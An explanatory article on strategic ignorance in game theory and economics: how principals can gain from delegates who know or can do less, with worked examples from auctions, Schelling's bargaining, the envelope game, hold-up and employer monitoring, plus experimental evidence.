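# Commitment through less informed or less capable delegates

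## How can it pay to send someone who knows less or can do less?

People, firms and states often act through someone else, such as a lawyer, a sales agent, an ambassador or, lately, a computer program. The sender is called the principal, and whoever acts for the principal is the delegate (economists usually say "agent"). A principal usually does better with a delegate who knows a great deal, reacts quickly and is free to decide what to do. But since the 1950s, economists and game theorists have worked out cases in which a principal does better with a delegate who lacks one of these advantages, because the people on the other side adjust their behaviour in response. The principal gains through commitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options in advance so that others come to expect a particular action.

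### A bidder that will not read the report

*Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) gives an invented example small enough to work through by hand. It involves a company that can choose how much to know, but no delegate yet.

A government agency wants to buy internet connectivity by auction. It needs one of two technical solutions, E or F, with equal probability, but lacks the expertise to tell which. It can give the bidders a report on its operations that would let them work this out. Two companies bid. The small one would serve only this agency. Before the auction, it can invest in the technology for E, the technology for F, or neither (M). The right investment lets it deliver cheaply and bid low, while investing in neither means bidding high. The large company has many other clients and will not build anything bespoke, so it chooses only between a high bid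 (H) and a low one (L). Each cell below lists the small company's payoff first and the large company's second.

If the agency needs E:

| Small company | Large bids H | Large bids L |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Invests in neither (M) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the agency needs F:

| Small company | Large bids H | Large bids L |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in E | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
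| Invests in neither (M) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in F | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies read the report and it points to E, the small company does best by investing in E whatever its rival does. It gets 3 rather than 2 or 0 against a high bid, and 1 rather than 0 or −2 against a low one. The large company can work this out. Against a rival that invests in E, it earns 0 with a high bid and 1 with a low bid, so it bids low and each company gets 1. If the report points to F, the same reasoning applies to the second table.

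Now suppose the small company publicly refuses to read the report, for instance by submitting its bid before the agency releases it. Investing in E is then equally likely to be right or wrong. Against a high bid it earns 3 or 0, an average of 1.5; against a low bid it earns 1 or −2, an average of −0.5. Investing in F has the same averages. Investing in neither earns 2 against a high bid and 0 against a low one, which is better in both cases, so the small company will not invest. The large company knows this and bids high, because that earns it 2 rather than 0. The small company also earns 2, twice what it earned when it read the report. The result is the same whether or not the large company has read the report.

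If the rival's bid is held fixed, reading the report raises the small company's payoff by 1, from 2 to 3 against a high bid and from 0 to 1 against a low one. But reading also causes the rival to switch from a high bid to a low one, which lowers the small company's payoff by 2. The small company would still be tempted to read the report secretly, because it would earn 3 if the rival kept bidding high. Its refusal to read therefore works only if the rival can see it and the small company cannot take it back.

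This hurts the agency, which wanted two low bids and the right solution and gets neither. The agency can respond, though, and the gain from 1 to 2 assumes that it doesn't. Most of Taneva and Wiseman's paper is about how a provider of information redesigns what it offers once recipients can refuse to look at it. They show that being able to refuse can leave every recipient worse off, even when the provider is trying to help them.

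### Why free information can hurt

A person deciding alone can't gain by knowing less. A walker who hears a free weather forecast can ignore it, so it can't leave her worse off. The mathematician David Blackwell gave this idea its standard form in 1953, when he proved that adding noise to an observation can never raise the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's choices (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014, *Value of information in noncooperative games*).

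In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. The usual way to predict behaviour in a game is to look for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls an equilibrium a complete prediction. When one player learns something and the others know that player has learned it, everyone's plans can change, and the old plans may no longer form an equilibrium.

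Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two manufacturers of the same good, where the second earns less if it sees the first one's output before choosing its own. Suppose the market price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the second firm can see the first one's output, the first makes 6 units, the second does best by making 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. This is the first-mover outcome, in which one side fixes its action and the other responds as best it can. The second firm would like to announce that it will make 4 units whatever it sees, but the announcement would not be credible. A threat or promise is credible if its maker would want, or be forced, to carry it out when the time comes, and once the first firm has made 6 units, the second would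 earn only 8 by making 4, rather than 9 by making 3. A second firm that truly could not see the first one's output would not have this problem, because it could not react to what the first firm did.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the claim that information can hurt a player, arguing that such examples wrongly compare the equilibria of two different games. If one player's information improves while everyone else's stays the same, including what they know about her, she cannot be worse off in equilibrium. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) puts the result in terms of awareness: information cannot hurt a player if the others do not know that she has it. This seems right, but the small bidder still loses money, because its rival knows that it is informed and not because of the information itself.

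The effect does not occur in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes. The opponent is already trying to do as much damage as possible, so a player loses no cooperation by becoming better informed. Ignorance can help only where the parties' interests partly overlap. In the auction, both companies prefer the outcome in which neither bids low, and the small company's refusal brings it about.

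Bertschinger and colleagues prove that nearly every game has some small change to its set-up that gives a player less information and a higher expected payoff, unless the allowed changes are restricted in advance. The auction is therefore not an isolated case. But the theorem is a weak guide to practice, because the helpful change may be an odd one that nobody could arrange.

### Schelling's weak negotiators

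The economist Thomas Schelling had the central idea well before most of this mathematics. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that it came to him in graduate school and that he then kept seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, starting with the Marshall Plan. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues that "weakness is often strength" and that bargaining strength does not reliably depend on intelligence, money or skill in debate. In his account, when each side would rather give way than lose the deal, the side that visibly cannot give way wins.

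His main example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows both facts, so the buyer's refusal to go higher is not credible. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all. He would then walk away rather than pay more, so the seller, who can see the contract, takes the $16,000.

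A delegate can commit the buyer in the same way as the bet. Suppose the buyer is an agent whom a board of directors has authorised to pay at most $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for several months. The agent may want the house as much as they do, but he has no power to pay more. The delay matters because if the seller could hold out for $19,000 and the agent could telephone the directors, they would rather raise his limit than lose a house worth $20,000, and he would be glad to have it raised. Changing an agreement later because both parties then prefer the change is called renegotiation, and the prospect of it can undo a commitment before anyone renegotiates. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing.

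He found the same logic in wage talks. Union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 and want $2 may stir up their members until the officials would lose their jobs for accepting much less than $2. This reduces the officials' own authority, so management faces a strike that the union's negotiators cannot call off. Similarly, if two parties bargain by letter and each signed offer binds its sender, the one who cannot receive mail may have the advantage, because no letter from the other side can stop him from committing himself.

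Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) extended this idea, often to delegates. It argued that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions and to meet demands". A business that hands its unpaid bills to a collecting agency no longer hears its debtors' pleas. Soldiers sent to calm a riot should be strangers to the town, keep moving, and show no sign that any message is getting through to them, because people have little reason to make threats that the soldiers won't receive. With a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so they cannot sell their votes and a bully gains nothing by threatening them.

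These are illustrations, not tests, and Schelling conceded in the essay that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident. He also warned that people who accept a limit the other side does not notice or understand give up flexibility (the ability to adjust an action to what one learns after the start) for nothing. And if the buyer commits to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Later theorists have turned the idea into formal models. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the power to commit comes from the cost of conceding, as it does in Schelling. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once in that model, but it also has equilibria in which agreement comes late.

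### What is missing, and who lacks it

Schelling's examples mix three kinds of limit on a delegate. The delegate may lack information, like a bidder who has not read the report. He may lack the ability to act, or to act quickly enough, like a driver who is already going too fast to stop and so leaves the other car to give way, however much both drivers know. Or he may lack authority, like the directors' agent, who can be as clever and well informed as anyone in the room. Some of these limits are easier to remove than others. A glance at the report is enough to inform the bidder, and a telephone call can restore the agent's authority, but a slow or incapable delegate is hard to improve at short notice. The limits also have different drawbacks. The agent without authority can still see that he is losing a good house, while the uninformed bidder gives up the chance to build what the customer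 needs.

The less informed person can also be the principal or one's later self. An employer who sees results but never learns the reasons behind them is hard to sway with a good excuse, and an employee who knows this may work harder. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the research, describes a gambler who wants to bet on his team to win both games of a doubleheader but suspects that he would pocket the money after a win in the first. He avoids watching the first game until betting on the second has closed. The review's example of an uninformed delegate is a union leader who does not ask the members whether they would accept management's first offer, so that he cannot reveal their answer or act on it.

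This differs from the better-known tactic of picking a delegate who wants something different from the principal. Schelling distinguished the two in 1956. A bargaining agent may carry fixed instructions, or may have incentives of his own, like an insurance company that takes a small claim to court to protect its reputation in later cases, when the driver it insures would have settled. The 1960 book adds the thugs whom extortionists employ because they do not shrink from carrying out threats. Those delegates are useful because of their goals, whereas the directors' agent and the uninformed bidder may share their principal's goals completely and differ only in their knowledge or power to act. If each delegate were given all the missing information, skill and authority, the thug would still carry out the threat, but the directors' agent would pay $19,000.

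People also avoid information to protect their peace of mind, which has little to do with bargaining. Golman and colleagues report that investors look at their portfolios less when the market is down. They also report an experiment in which 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 rather than learn whether they carried one type of herpes virus, and 16 per cent did so for the type they thought more serious. Many of these people would presumably have done the same even if nobody else could react to what they learned. Strategic ignorance, by contrast, means declining free and useful information because of how others, or one's later self, will behave as a result.

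Deniability is closer to a borderline case. Taneva and Wiseman mention drug company executives and regulators who refuse to hear the details of clinical trials so that they can plead ignorance if the drug turns out to be unsafe. Their example is Ketek, an antibiotic that has been linked to liver failure. Golman and colleagues count such behaviour as strategic, which is loosely true, since the executives are thinking about how others will treat them. But their ignorance is meant to reduce blame afterwards. Unlike the small bidder's refusal to read, it doesn't make any threat or promise more believable beforehand.

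## When does refusing to learn something win another party's cooperation?

A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses this example to ask when people benefit from agreeing to help without finding out how much effort it will take. Asking is sensible, since the paper might be very long, but it also shows that the colleague's willingness depends on the length. An author who needs a reliable reader may prefer someone who will help regardless. Like the small bidder in the auction, the colleague who doesn't ask gives up useful information, and gains if this changes what somebody else does.

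### The envelope game

Hoffman and his co-authors turned the idea into a game with many rounds, in which a sealed envelope contains the cost of helping. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) reduced the game to a single encounter, and Christian Hilbe and Laura Schmid returned to it in a 2021 chapter on strategic ignorance. The single encounter has two players, here called the helper and the partner, and four stages.

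1. Chance sets the cost of helping, which is high with probability p and low otherwise. Both players know p, but the actual cost is in the envelope.
2. The helper either opens the envelope or leaves it sealed, and the partner sees which.
3. The partner stays or leaves. If he leaves, the game ends and both players get 0.
4. If he has stayed, the helper either cooperates or defects, meaning that she lets him down.

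When the helper cooperates, she gets a benefit b1 minus the cost, which is either low (cL) or high (cH), and the partner gets b2. When she defects, she gets d1 and he gets d2. The table uses b1 = 4, cL = 1, cH = 5, d1 = 1, b2 = 2 and d2 = −4.

| What happens | Helper | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Partner stays, helper cooperates, cost is low | 3 | 2 |
| Partner stays, helper cooperates, cost is high | −1 | 2 |
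| Partner stays, helper defects | 1 | −4 |

The way to solve such a game is to start at the last stage and work backwards. A helper who has opened the envelope cooperates if the cost is low, because 3 is more than 1, and defects if it is high, because 1 is more than −1. The partner can foresee this, but he does not know the cost himself. If he stays with a helper who has looked, he expects (1 − p) × b2 + p × d2. This is negative, so that he does better to leave, whenever

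p > b2 / (b2 − d2) = 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3.

A helper who has left the envelope sealed has to do the same thing whatever the cost turns out to be. Cooperating earns her b1 − (1 − p) × cL − p × cH on average, and defecting earns her d1. She therefore cooperates whenever

p < (b1 − cL − d1) / (cH − cL) = (4 − 1 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

The partner can work this out too, so he stays. When p is between 1/3 and 1/2, he stays if the helper hasn't looked and leaves if she has. At p = 0.4, a helper who doesn't look earns 4 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.4. If she looks, the partner expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 from staying, so he leaves and she earns 0.

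Refusing to look gains the helper nothing outside this range. At p = 0.2 the partner stays either way, and she earns 2.6 if she looks but only 2.2 if she doesn't. At p = 0.6 she would defect even without looking, so he leaves whether or not she looks. Refusing to look also wins his cooperation only if he has a lot to lose from a defection. If he lost only 1 instead of 4, he would stay with an informed helper until p reached 2/3, and by then a helper who hadn't looked would no longer cooperate.

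### Why ignorance pays where looking would be most useful

Suppose the partner would stay no matter what the helper did. Looking would then benefit the helper at every p between 0 and 1. When p is below 1/2, a helper who doesn't look cooperates. Looking lets her defect when the cost is high and get 1 instead of −1, for an average gain of 2p. When p is above 1/2, a helper who doesn't look defects, so looking lets her cooperate when the cost is low, for an average gain of 2 × (1 − p). The value of looking therefore rises to 1 at p = 1/2 and then falls.

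The range in which ignorance helps ends exactly at that peak, for any payoffs that fit the game. At this upper bound, a helper who hasn't looked is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the information is most useful to her there. Her partner objects to her looking only because the envelope's contents might change her decision, and if they couldn't, they would be no use to her either. Just above 1/2 the information is still very useful, but refusing it no longer helps, because she would defect even without looking.

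At p = 0.4 the helper gives up information worth 0.8 to keep a relationship worth 1.4. Like the small bidder, she would do even better by looking in secret, which would earn her 2.2.

Honest talk can sometimes replace ignorance. It can't when d1 = 1, because a helper who finds that the cost is high wants the partner to stay so that she can defect, and would therefore tell him the cost was low. But suppose letting him down also hurts her, so that d1 = −0.5. If he stays when the cost is high, she still defects, since −0.5 is better than −1, but she would rather he left, which gives her 0. She then has no reason to lie. She can look, tell him to leave if the cost is high and to stay if it is low, and he can believe her. At p = 0.4 this earns her 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 1.4 for not looking.

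The partner gets only 1.2 here and would have got 2 if she had left the envelope sealed, so he may still wish she hadn't looked. But he has no reason to leave a helper who has looked and asks him to stay. Similarly, it does little harm to ask how long the paper is if the colleague would otherwise refuse straight away. The author's main worry is a colleague who agrees and then never sends comments.

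### When the relationship continues

In Hoffman and colleagues' original game, the partner decides after each round whether to continue, so he can punish a helper for defecting or merely for looking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of cooperation is worth 1 to the helper and that the relationship survives each round with probability 0.8. Lasting cooperation is worth 5 to her on average. Defecting would bring her 2 in 80% of rounds and 12 in the other 20%, an average of 4.

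If the partner leaves only when the helper defects, she looks every time and defects when she sees a temptation of 12, because the relationship is worth only 5 to her. If he also leaves when she looks, opening the envelope ends the relationship, so she may as well defect whatever she finds. Looking and defecting is worth 4 on average, which is less than the 5 she gets from keeping the relationship, so she leaves the envelope sealed. An informed helper is trustworthy only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation she will ever meet, whereas for an uninformed helper it has to be worth more than the average temptation. The second condition is much easier to meet when large temptations are rare.

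A critic could ask why the partner should punish a helper who looked but then cooperated. Hoffman and colleagues answer that even a small chance that some helpers look gives the partner reason to pay attention. Their model does not guarantee trust, because it always has another equilibrium in which the helper defects and the partner leaves. They simulated populations that learn or evolve, starting from thousands of random mixtures of strategies. Some populations ended up in that equilibrium, and others reached cooperation with or without looking. They also apply the model to love, taboos and political principle, which seems a stretch for such a small game. They concede that nobody has yet shown that taboos arise where temptations are rare and large, as the theory requires.

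### Protecting a supplier's investment

Ignorance can also make a trading partner willing to invest. Economists call it hold-up when one side spends money on a relationship and the other then uses its bargaining position to take the proceeds. Suppose a manufacturer values a part at 100. A supplier can make the part for less than 100 only if it first spends 6 on tooling. After that, production costs 50 with probability 0.3 and 80 otherwise. The manufacturer then names a price, which the supplier can accept or reject.

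If the manufacturer will learn the supplier's production cost, it will offer 50 when the cost is 50 and 80 when the cost is 80. The supplier would never recover the 6 it spends on tooling, so it doesn't buy the tooling, and both companies earn nothing. If everyone knows the manufacturer cannot learn the cost, it has to pick a single price. The supplier would always accept 80, which leaves the manufacturer with 20. Offering 50 would leave it with 50, but the supplier would accept only three times in ten, for an average of 15. The manufacturer therefore offers 80. The supplier makes 30 when its cost is low, an average of 9, which covers the tooling and leaves 3. The supplier therefore buys the tooling, and the manufacturer earns 20 instead of 0.

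As in the envelope game, this works only when the chance of a low cost is in a middle range. Below 20 per cent, the supplier could not expect to recover its investment of 6. Above 40 per cent, the manufacturer would gamble on offering 50, and a supplier that foresaw this would not invest. An enforceable contract with a price of 80 would also solve the problem without anyone having to be ignorant. The argument matters most when the parties cannot write such a contract, perhaps because they don't yet know exactly what the part will be.

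Jean Tirole (1986), William Rogerson (1992) and Faruk Gul (2001) analysed hold-up with private information of this kind. In Gul's model, the buyer invests, and the seller cannot see the investment but makes all the price offers. If the seller can make offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently, but the seller still gets the whole surplus. Hiding an investment may therefore preserve the incentive to invest without leaving the investor better off.

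The side that receives the offer may also want to know less. Anke Kessler showed in *The Value of Ignorance* (1998) that a supplier may prefer to be imperfectly informed about its own costs even when full information is free. To see why, suppose the part is again worth 100 to the buyer, the supplier's cost is equally likely to be 50 or 80, and the buyer names the price.

- If the buyer knows that the supplier has learned its cost, it offers 50. The supplier accepts half the time, which gives the buyer 25 on average, more than the 20 it would get by offering 80. The supplier earns nothing.
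- If the buyer knows that the supplier hasn't learned its cost, it offers 65, the average cost, and the supplier again earns nothing on average.
- If the buyer knows only that there is an 80 per cent chance that the supplier has learned its cost, an offer of 50 or 80 gives the buyer an average of 20. An offer of 65 attracts both a supplier that knows its cost is low and one that doesn't know its cost. Together these make up 60 per cent of cases, which gives the buyer 21. It offers 65, and a supplier that knows its cost is 50 makes 15. Before finding out anything, the supplier can expect to earn 6.

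The chance that the supplier is ignorant keeps the price up even when the supplier is informed. This leaves the buyer worse off, earning 21 instead of the 25 it would get from a fully informed supplier. In the tooling example, by contrast, ignorance left both sides better off.

### Whether people use ignorance when it pays

All of this assumes that players can work out when learning a freely available fact will hurt them. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested this assumption at the University of Copenhagen. In the main version, 72 people played 15 rounds in pairs that changed at random. In each pair, players A and B each claimed a share of 100 points, and if the claims added up to more than 100, neither got anything. B first decided whether he would see A's claim before making his own, and A learned what B had decided. Then A made a claim, followed by B.

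If B is going to see the claim, A can demand nearly everything, because B's best reply is to take whatever is left. B should therefore refuse to look, since a large demand he won't see can't push him into a small one, and an even split is then the natural outcome.

Fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused to look at A's claim at first, but more than 85 per cent did by the last rounds. B players averaged 46.3 points when they refused and 31.2 when they looked, so most of them were passing up a valuable and free move in the early rounds. The players chose whether to look, so this comparison isn't randomized. But A players' demands support the theory's explanation, since they asked for an average of 49.6 points from a B who would not see the claim and 63.3 from one who would.

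The gap would have been wider if everyone had cared only about points, because in theory a B who looks then gets at most 1 point. In a companion version in which B always saw the claim, about 70 per cent of B players who faced a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing. A players therefore had reason not to demand too much. B's refusal to look also prevented many of these breakdowns. Pairs collected an average of 92.4 of the 100 points when B refused to look, compared with 77.1 when he looked.

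Poulsen and Roos also ran a version in which A could not see B's decision. Refusing to look is then pointless, and only 18 per cent of decisions were refusals. Players earned 21.4 points on average when they refused and 33.7 when they looked. Most chose to look from the start, which suggests that people recognise helpful information more easily than harmful information. Poulsen (2008), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, an earlier account of the research, attributes the slow learning to a bias towards thinking that information is good.

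More complicated settings may be harder still. Poulsen and Roos contrast their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which two firms chose when to set their output. Moving early was the best choice whatever the rival did, yet a substantial share of players waited. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let people choose whether to learn which of two games they were about to play, and told the other player about that choice. Participants did recognise that forgoing the information could lead the other player to cooperate more.

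Two players can also stay ignorant of the same fact. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues), players could decline to learn how many rounds they would play. Normally cooperation collapses near the end, when players have little future cooperation left to protect. Pairs who didn't know the number of rounds avoided that collapse, although their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game.

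### How the other side reacts to deliberate ignorance

The theory treats a refusal to look as information about what someone will do next, but people may also take it as a sign of bad character. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) examined this in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, with 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer chose between two ways of dividing money, and a responder could accept the choice or reject it and leave both with nothing. The proposer always got €6 under option A and €4 under option B. In half the cases, the responder got €1 under A and €5 under B. In the other half, the responder's amounts were reversed. The responder always knew which case applied.

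When A was bad for the responder, 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept it if the proposer automatically knew this, compared with 15 of 16 if she could not know. Proposers who were kept ignorant earned an average of €5.69, while those who were kept informed earned €5.19.

The advantage shrank when proposers could choose whether to look. When responders knew for certain that the proposer had declined to look, 7 of 12 accepted the bad offer, compared with 14 of 35 when she had looked. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance. Even if it was real, a proposer who declined to look and made the bad offer would have earned less on average. A 7 in 12 chance of €6 is worth €3.50, while a proposer who looked could offer B and be sure of €4, since every responder accepted it.

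In another version, attempts to look succeeded only half the time, so the responder could not tell a proposer who had refused to look from one who had tried and failed. The bad offer was accepted by 21 of 31 responders when the proposer was ignorant and by 8 of 20 when the proposer was informed. Ignorant proposers earned €5.20 on average and informed ones €4.83, yet 76 per cent of proposers tried to look.

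Conrads and Irlenbusch conclude that proposers in this version earned more by staying ignorant, but those attempts may not have been a mistake. At the observed acceptance rate, the bad offer was worth about €4.06 to an ignorant proposer, barely more than the €4 from offering B, so the reported gap in earnings was probably due partly to chance in who was matched with whom. Some proposers may also have looked because they wanted to be fair. Of the 20 who found out that A was bad for the responder, 17 offered B.

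The experiment also differs from the envelope game in how ignorance works. A responder who cared only about money would accept every offer, whatever the proposer knew. Here he is deciding how much to blame her, so the result is closer to deniability than to commitment. Blame can also work against the ignorant side. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite an experiment by Roth and Murnighan (1982) in which negotiators made lower offers to opponents who they knew had not been told how much money was at stake.

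Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2016) ran the closest test of the envelope game. In two online experiments, people could help someone else at a cost, and other participants then decided how far to trust them with money. The first experiment recorded whether people checked the exact cost before deciding, and the second recorded how long they spent considering it. People were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they had decided. The other participants trusted uncalculating helpers more than those who had weighed the cost, and the uncalculating helpers were more trustworthy.

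The theory predicts this, but the evidence has since weakened. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments and tested one central result from each. For the experiment by Jordan and her co-authors, they recruited 1,826 people, compared with 735 in the original, and did not find a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. They did not retest the original paper's other findings, which may still hold.

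## Why might an employer gain from monitoring less?

When a worker's project fails, his employer will usually want to know why. He may have been lazy, unlucky or bad at the job, and the answer helps her decide whether to keep him. But if he expects her to find out, he may have less reason to work hard. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that cheaper information about a worker's performance can therefore leave the employer worse off, because it makes it harder for her to commit to threats. She may do better with an arm's-length relationship, in which she sees results but chooses not to learn the reasons.

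The uninformed party is now the principal, and the worker is her delegate. Aghion and Tirole (1997) summarise the set-up in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. The employer publicly chooses how accurately to monitor the worker's ability. He works harder if her monitoring is poor, because he has to produce good results to convince her that he is able, whereas accurate monitoring would show her his ability anyway.

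Accurate monitoring makes an employer's threat not to renegotiate less credible. Suppose the contract ends the job after a bad result. If the employer then learns from monitoring that the worker is able, she would rather keep him and he would rather stay, so they renegotiate. A worker who foresees this knows that he may keep his job even if he fails. An employer who has seen only the bad result has less reason to give him another chance.

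### An example with two periods

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all workers are able, and at first neither the employer nor the worker knows whether the worker is able. His chance of success depends on his ability and on whether he makes an effort.

| | With effort | Without effort |
|---|---|---|
| Able worker | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Less able worker | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Success is worth 10 to the employer, and keeping the job is worth 10 to the worker. Making an effort lowers his payoff by 2. The employer first decides whether she will learn the worker's ability, and he sees her decision. He then chooses whether to make an effort, and both see the result. She then keeps him for a second period or replaces him with a new worker of unknown ability. Nobody makes an effort in the second period, because there is no longer a job to protect. In that period, an able worker is worth 6 to her,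 a less able one 2, and a new one 4 on average.

Suppose the employer sees only results, and the worker makes an effort. If he succeeds, the chance that he is able rises to 64 per cent, which makes him worth about 4.6 to her. A new worker is worth 4, so she keeps him. If he fails, the chance falls to one in six and he is worth only about 2.7, so she prefers a new worker. The threat of dismissal is therefore credible. It would be credible even if she thought he had made no effort, because after a failure he would still be worth only about 3.3. Effort raises his chance of keeping the job by 0.3, which is worth 3 to him and costs him 2, so he makes it. The employer gets 7 on average in the first period and 4.4 in the second, or 11.4 in all.

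If the employer monitors and learns the worker's ability, she keeps him if he is able and replaces him if he isn't, whatever the result of his work. This raises her second-period payoff to 5. But effort no longer affects whether he keeps the job, so he makes none, and her first-period payoff falls to 4, for a total of 9. The worker expects 5 whether or not she monitors. With monitoring, he has an even chance of keeping a job worth 10; without it, his chance rises to 70 per cent, but the cost of effort offsets the gain.

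Monitoring lowers the employer's payoff by 3 in the first period and raises it by 0.6 in the second. It is therefore better for her if the second period counts more than five times as much as the first, as could easily be true of a job that someone will hold for decades after a short trial. Staying at arm's length also fails if replacing a worker costs more than about 1.3, because the employer would then keep a worker who had failed, even without knowing his ability.

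The example assumes a fixed pool of applicants. In *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2023), a firm with noisier internal information can also attract better managers on average, although it then makes worse investment decisions.

### Promises, bonuses and reputation

An employer who could bind herself to a promise would not need to stay ignorant of her workers' abilities. She could promise to keep anyone who succeeded and dismiss anyone who failed, whatever their ability, which would give her 11.4. She could raise that to about 11.7 by keeping only one in three of the less able workers who succeeded, which would leave just enough reward for effort.

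Such a promise is hard to enforce, because the only other party to the contract is the worker the employer spares, and he won't complain. *Constraining to Motivate* (2021) similarly assumes, for delegates in general, that a principal can commit to limits on what a delegate may choose but decides whether to keep him based on what suits her at the time.

She might instead pay a bonus for success. If she monitors, the bonus has to be at least 6.67 to make effort worthwhile, so she would pay 4.67 on average for extra output worth 3. Even if she cut basic pay until the worker was no better off than before, she would still have to pay him 2 to make up for his effort. Her total would be 10, better than 9 but worse than 11.4. The threat of dismissal costs her less because the worker already values the job. With bonuses available, though, monitoring is better for her once the second period counts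 more than about 3.3 times as much as the first, instead of five times.

Reputation is a stronger alternative to ignorance as a way of making the threat of dismissal credible. Suppose the employer fills the same job repeatedly, and later workers can see whom she keeps. Keeping an able worker who failed gains her 2, because he is worth 6 and his replacement 4. If later workers then stop believing her threat, she loses 2.4 on each of them. She therefore does better to dismiss him if there is at least a 45 per cent chance, after each worker, that she will need to fill the job again.

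That isn't a demanding condition for a large firm. Crémer's argument probably matters most where an employer hires rarely, or where outsiders cannot tell whether she has kept her word. For example, if people can disagree about whether a result was bad, later workers may not know that she spared anyone.

Employers also learn things unrelated to the worker. Bozzoli and Pommey (2026), in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, study a project owner who discovers only after the work is done how much she would give up by continuing. When she designs the right to end the contract, she must weigh her freedom to leave against the worker's incentives. The risk is that she will dismiss a worker who did well, whereas Crémer's employer keeps one who did badly.

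### What she should avoid learning

The problem can arise even if the employer looks into the reasons only after a failure, and keeps the worker if he turns out to be able. Effort then raises his chance of keeping the job from 60 to 75 per cent, which is worth 1.5 to him. This is less than the cost of effort, so he stops trying.

A little monitoring can still help. If the employer commits to learning the ability of one worker in three, chosen at random, effort still makes a difference in the other two-thirds of cases. Effort is then worth 2 to the worker, which just covers its cost. The employer gets 7 in the first period and 4.6 in the second, or 11.6 in all. If she checks slightly more often, workers stop making an effort and her total drops to about 8.6. The example therefore supports reducing monitoring but not eliminating it.

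She also has to resist looking later. Once the work is done, learning the worker's ability can no longer discourage it, and the information would be worth about 0.7 to her after a success and 0.3 after a failure. If finding out costs more than it is worth, she won't do it, and the worker can count on that. If it costs nothing, she will look, and he will expect her to. Her payoff is 11.4 when the information is expensive and 9 when it is free, a simple example of Crémer's result.

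If an able worker fails but learns his own ability and can prove it, he will bring the employer the evidence, and she will want to keep him. Workers who bring no evidence then reveal that they are less able, so she learns everyone's ability. To stay ignorant, she would have to refuse to hear appeals or leave dismissals to someone the workers cannot reach. Schelling's collecting agency similarly spares a business from hearing its debtors' pleas.

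None of this applies to information about effort. If the employer could see whether the worker tried, but not how able he was, she would still keep those who succeeded and replace those who failed. She could also pay people directly for trying. Aghion and Tirole note that in ordinary models of monitoring, both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling company money. In those models, more checking makes people behave better.

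Less monitoring can also make a worker shirk less if his pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level, as Cowen and Glazer (1996) argue in *More monitoring can induce less effort*. Suppose a worker loses his bonus if his employer finds him idle more than 10 per cent of the time. If she measures his time exactly, he can safely be idle for 9 per cent of it. If she makes only a few random checks, they could by chance catch him idle more often than he really is, so he has to idle less to be safe. This effect doesn't depend on renegotiation, so it could occur even if the employer always kept her promises.

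Restricting information can affect honesty as well as effort. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, showed that restricting the flow of information between principal and delegate can strengthen the delegate's incentive to reveal his private information.

### Selling a firm in order to know less about it

An employer will find it hard to ignore information she already has. Michael Riordan and Klaus Schmidt both argued in 1990 that an employer could avoid having that information by not owning the business, because owners see accounts that outsiders don't.

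Riordan applied the idea to vertical integration, in which one firm owns successive stages of production. When a manufacturer buys its supplier, it learns the supplier's costs, and the two no longer waste effort bargaining over facts that only one of them knows. But *Vertical Integration* (Riordan 2007) explains that this knowledge also weakens the incentive of the supplier's managers, who are now employees, to invest in the business. The owner can see what their investment has achieved and take the proceeds. In the earlier example, the supplier bought tooling only because the manufacturer could not learn its production cost.

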